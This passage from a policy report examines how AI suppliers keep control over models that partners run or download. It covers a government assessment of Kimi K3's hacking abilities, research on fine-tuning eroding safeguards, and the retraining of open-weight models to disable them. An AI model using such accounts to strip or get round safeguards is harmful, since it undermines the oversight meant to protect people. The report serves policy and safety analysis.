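The supplier has less control when a closed model runs on a partner's computers. It sees only what the contract allows, such as usage logs or audit results, and improved safeguards take effect only once the partner installs them. If the partner breaks the terms, the supplier can withhold the next version or go to court. Running the model in a sealed area of the hardware that the computer's owner cannot open could enforce some terms. Gomes notes that most such systems rely on ordinary processors, and that graphics chips ran DeepSeek's models about 12 times as fast on average in tests. Sealed hardware is therefore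 practical for small models but not yet for the largest.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses nearly all control over how people use them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), nobody can monitor such models centrally, and users can easily switch off filters that run alongside them. People have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Many models are also modified several times in different countries, which makes them hard to trace. The developer may still have some legal rights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but it would have to discover a breach before enforcing the terms.

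Taught know-how leaves the supplier with even less control, because all it can do is refuse to teach more.

### The seven cases side by side

The table lists each case's security conditions separately from its safety practices.

| Case | Security conditions | Safety practices | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's Chinese partners | No military sales, and limits on markets | None reported | Withhold newer designs and support |
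| Imagination's Chinese customers | "Permitted use" terms, unpublished | None reported | Withhold updates and support |
| Microsoft and G42 | Customer checks, a ban on training by Chinese companies, and guarded chips | A promise of "best practices", and G42's own framework | Seek penalties, withdraw cloud services |
| Chinese developers in Southeast Asia | Checks on who owns the tenant | None known | Switch off the servers, though the tenant keeps its model |
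| Anthropic's foreign customers | Limits on who may use the models | Testing with the government, stronger safeguards and reports of misuse | Monitor, update and cut off |
| Zhipu's business abroad | None known in its contracts | None known for customers | Withhold support, but not recall published weights |
| American AI Exports Program | Cybersecurity standards and export compliance | Not required for selection | Depends on each contract |

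The blanks for the two chip designers are unsurprising. In the other cases, it matters more that the published terms cover in detail who may use the technology but include very little about how anyone should test a model before releasing it. Some contracts, including the one between Microsoft and G42, are secret and may contain more.

Only Anthropic's commitments describe safety practices in any detail, and they bind Anthropic rather than its customers. Foreign customers benefit from the safeguards while they use Anthropic's servers, but they don't learn how to build their own. A customer that later switches to a model on its own computers would have to start from scratch. The Seoul pledge probably influenced G42's own framework more than Microsoft did.

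One likely reason for the imbalance is that governments wrote most of the conditions to keep technology away from China and military users. Officials can check a company's owners or count its chips fairly easily, but checking whether a model is dangerous requires access to the model and staff who know how to test it.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

A government can test a model itself, without relying on the developer's partner. On 23 July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities.

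UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used two main tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, with its points coming from intermediate steps. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 per cent. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven.

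One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The evaluators also based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and provides the initial access. Their simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so many real networks would be harder to break into.

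Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the result does not show that those models are better protected. The evaluators also did not test whether Kimi K3 refuses other kinds of dangerous requests. But the model had little protection against hacking requests, so publishing the weights could not have removed much.

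In a separate comparison, AISI found that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones on hacking tasks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best abilities may become available "without the same safeguards". Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

### Whether safeguards survive retraining

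A company that licenses or downloads a model often wants to train it further, for example on data from its own language or industry. This extra training can accidentally weaken the model's safeguards.

*SafeGene* (2026) measured how training on ordinary tasks affected safety in five families of models. Attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time on average after the training, up from 32.2 per cent before. Adding a reusable component designed to restore safety lowered the rate to 28.4 per cent, and the models did their new tasks about as well as without it.

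Medical training has had mixed effects on model safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Safety was worse in the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe lines but better in UltraMedical. In MedGemma, the result depended on model size. The paper concluded that developers can specialise a model without making it less safe, but must plan for this and test the result.

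According to *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), the company that did the extra training is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage to the model's safety. Some methods build protection into the extra training, so they require that company's training data. Others patch the finished model by comparing it with earlier versions, which the developer of a closed model may not have shared. Partners could each supply what the other lacks, but their contract would have to say who does the work. A company that downloads an open-weight model has no partner to share the work with and may not realise the work is needed.

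Testing the retrained model on one standard set of questions isn't enough. Seth and colleagues note that publicly released models from the same family can do well on one safety test and badly on another. Their software combines seven tests and separately checks whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

Deliberate attacks on safeguards are a harder problem. Methods for making open-weight models resist them remain immature, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that even the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only a limited amount of hostile retraining. It recommends judging an open-weight model by what it could do after such retraining, as well as by how it behaves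 at release.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to work better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that this builds in safeguards that resist tampering. A model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge to recover, wherever it runs. But the method protects only against the dangers the original developer chose to exclude, and a user might supply the missing information from elsewhere. It also does nothing about a partner that has learned to train its own models on data it chooses.

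### Ratings of developers by country

Independent ratings give some idea of which safety practices a developer could pass on. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Country of owner | Scores | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
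| United States | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, xAI 0.65 | 1.78 |
| China | Zhipu 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 | 0.74 |
| France | Mistral 0.33 | 0.33 |

American companies do better on average, but xAI scores below both Zhipu and Alibaba, and even Anthropic gets only a C+. The institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when risks become too high. The practices that a foreign partner might copy from the leading companies are therefore still changing.

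None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, though Zhipu had promised one at the Seoul summit two years earlier. The institute credits Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers, but says the ratings of all three largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts.

The grades partly measure how much a company discloses. Information sharing is one of the six areas assessed, and only five companies answered the institute's survey. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to do so. The institute also campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, so its reviewers may be stricter than others. The grades don't cover Moonshot or G42.

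Buying from a company in an allied country doesn't guarantee better safety practices. A European business that replaced Claude with a Mistral model after the June control would have moved from the highest-rated developer to the lowest-rated. If the business ran the model itself, its own safeguards would also matter.

### Does partnership spread safety or capability?

Suppliers could use partnerships to demand better safety practices. A contract can require tests before a launch and incident reports afterwards, and a partner that wants the next chip or model has a reason to comply. G42's break with its Chinese suppliers shows that a company will make expensive changes to keep American ones. But no supplier or government is yet known to have used this leverage to make a partner test its models for dangerous capabilities.

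Staff who work together might also pick up each other's habits. The best-known example in AI mainly concerns capability. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Its first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, which made much deeper neural networks practical to train, and developers around the world adopted the design. Bucknall and colleagues add that American joint ventures significantly boosted China's technology industry. There is no comparable record of safety practices spreading through shared staff, perhaps because most companies began testing models for dangerous capabilities only a few years ago.

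Shared tests have a better record, although governments have done much of the work. For example, British and American officials assessed Kimi K3 together. Government institutes from several countries have also run a joint pilot test with software from Britain and Singapore, and an international network on AI measurement met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on best practice, according to AISI. A company can adopt a published test without a commercial partnership.

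The case against partnership is that capability spreads faster than safety practices and lasts longer. A partner can use a new chip, model or skill immediately, and has a commercial reason to. Safety testing costs money, may delay a product and has to be repeated for each new version. If the partnership ends, joint testing ends too, but the partner keeps the capability, as AMD's Chinese licensees did.

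Supporters can answer that refusing a partnership does not always keep the capability from spreading. A company that can download Kimi K3 will have a capable model either way, so refusing only gives up the supplier's chance to influence how the company uses the model. This argument is convincing for hosted models, because the supplier can add safeguards and withdraw access, but much less so for teaching a partner to design chips or train models, because the supplier loses its influence once the partner has learned enough.

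### Does restriction push users toward less supervised models?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to AI may make it less safe. If governments offer no supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies outside Western rules and models that nobody monitors. He also thinks restrictions would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign suppliers, because few have the chips to train their own models.

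His evidence that restrictions displace users is indirect:

- **Smuggling.** The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that buyers evaded a control on hardware. It does not show that anyone gave up a supervised model for an unsupervised one.
- **The growth of open models.** By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. Users may have wanted low prices, privacy or the freedom to adapt a model, and many of them faced no restriction on the alternatives.
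- **Banned tools at work.** In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. People did get around a ban here, but it was their employer's. Many public tools also run on the developer's servers, where the developer can still watch for misuse.

None of this measures how many people change models because of a government restriction, or how well anyone supervises the models they choose.

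OpenAI's withdrawal from China in 2024 is a closer parallel, although it was the company's own decision. Chinese developers immediately offered to take over its customers, so some displacement is likely. But those customers could move to other hosted models, with a different company supervising them, as Anthropic's customers could in June 2026.

Researchers could test for displacement by comparing downloads of open-weight models in countries that lose access to a closed model with downloads in similar countries that keep it. The June control doesn't allow this comparison because Fable 5 went offline everywhere. Kimi K3's release, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, would also have increased downloads regardless of the control. Without a better comparison, displacement remains a plausible risk of unknown size.

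Gomes wants governments to combine wider access with controls built into the chips. For example, a chip could produce a signed record of any large training run and lose some of its abilities if it failed to report on schedule. A government could make such features a condition of export. He acknowledges that older chips without these features would stay in use for years and that chipmakers may not cooperate. The proposed records would show how much computing a developer used and on which hardware, but not whether it had tested the resulting model.

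### Can safety know-how be shared without capability?

A supplier that wants its partner to be careful, but not more capable, needs to know which safety practices it can teach without passing on other capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues consider this question for rival countries, asking whether cooperation in each of four areas of safety research would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, reveal other secrets or create an opening for sabotage.

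| Area | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Inspectors may learn about hardware or security systems |
| Protocols | Shared rules for reporting incidents | Countries may shape the rules to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A rival may use them to build capability or plant a hidden flaw |
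| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | The tests may reveal security secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

The experts consider verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, though they do not advise against the other two. Their judgments come from reasoning rather than experiments. A commercial partner would also worry about trade secrets, which might rule out some inspections that governments could accept.

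Some safety techniques are hard to separate from capability. Developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on people's ratings of its answers. This method also makes the model more useful, so sharing the method with a partner helps the partner build a better product. Rules for reporting incidents, by contrast, reveal very little about how to train a model.

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The devices did not make the weapons more powerful or accurate. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that early versions of the devices were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons.

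In the 1990s, engineers from two American satellite companies helped to investigate Chinese rocket failures without the export licences that the US government said they needed. Long March rockets had failed while launching a satellite built by Hughes in January 1995 and another built by Space Systems/Loral in February 1996. Insurers wanted to know that the rockets were safe to use again, but the engineers' advice could also make missiles more reliable. A House committee concluded in 1999 that the companies had helped to improve Chinese rockets. Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million settlement in 2003. By then Congress had put commercial satellites under stricter export controls.

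An AI company could face a similar problem if it helped a foreign partner find out why a model had failed. The explanation might prevent an accident, but it might also make the model more reliable at tasks the company's government regards as dangerous. If the partner were on the Entity List, as Zhipu is, an American company might need an export licence even to send it unpublished testing software. US export controls generally don't cover published material, so publication may be the simplest way to share tests that reveal no dangerous methods.
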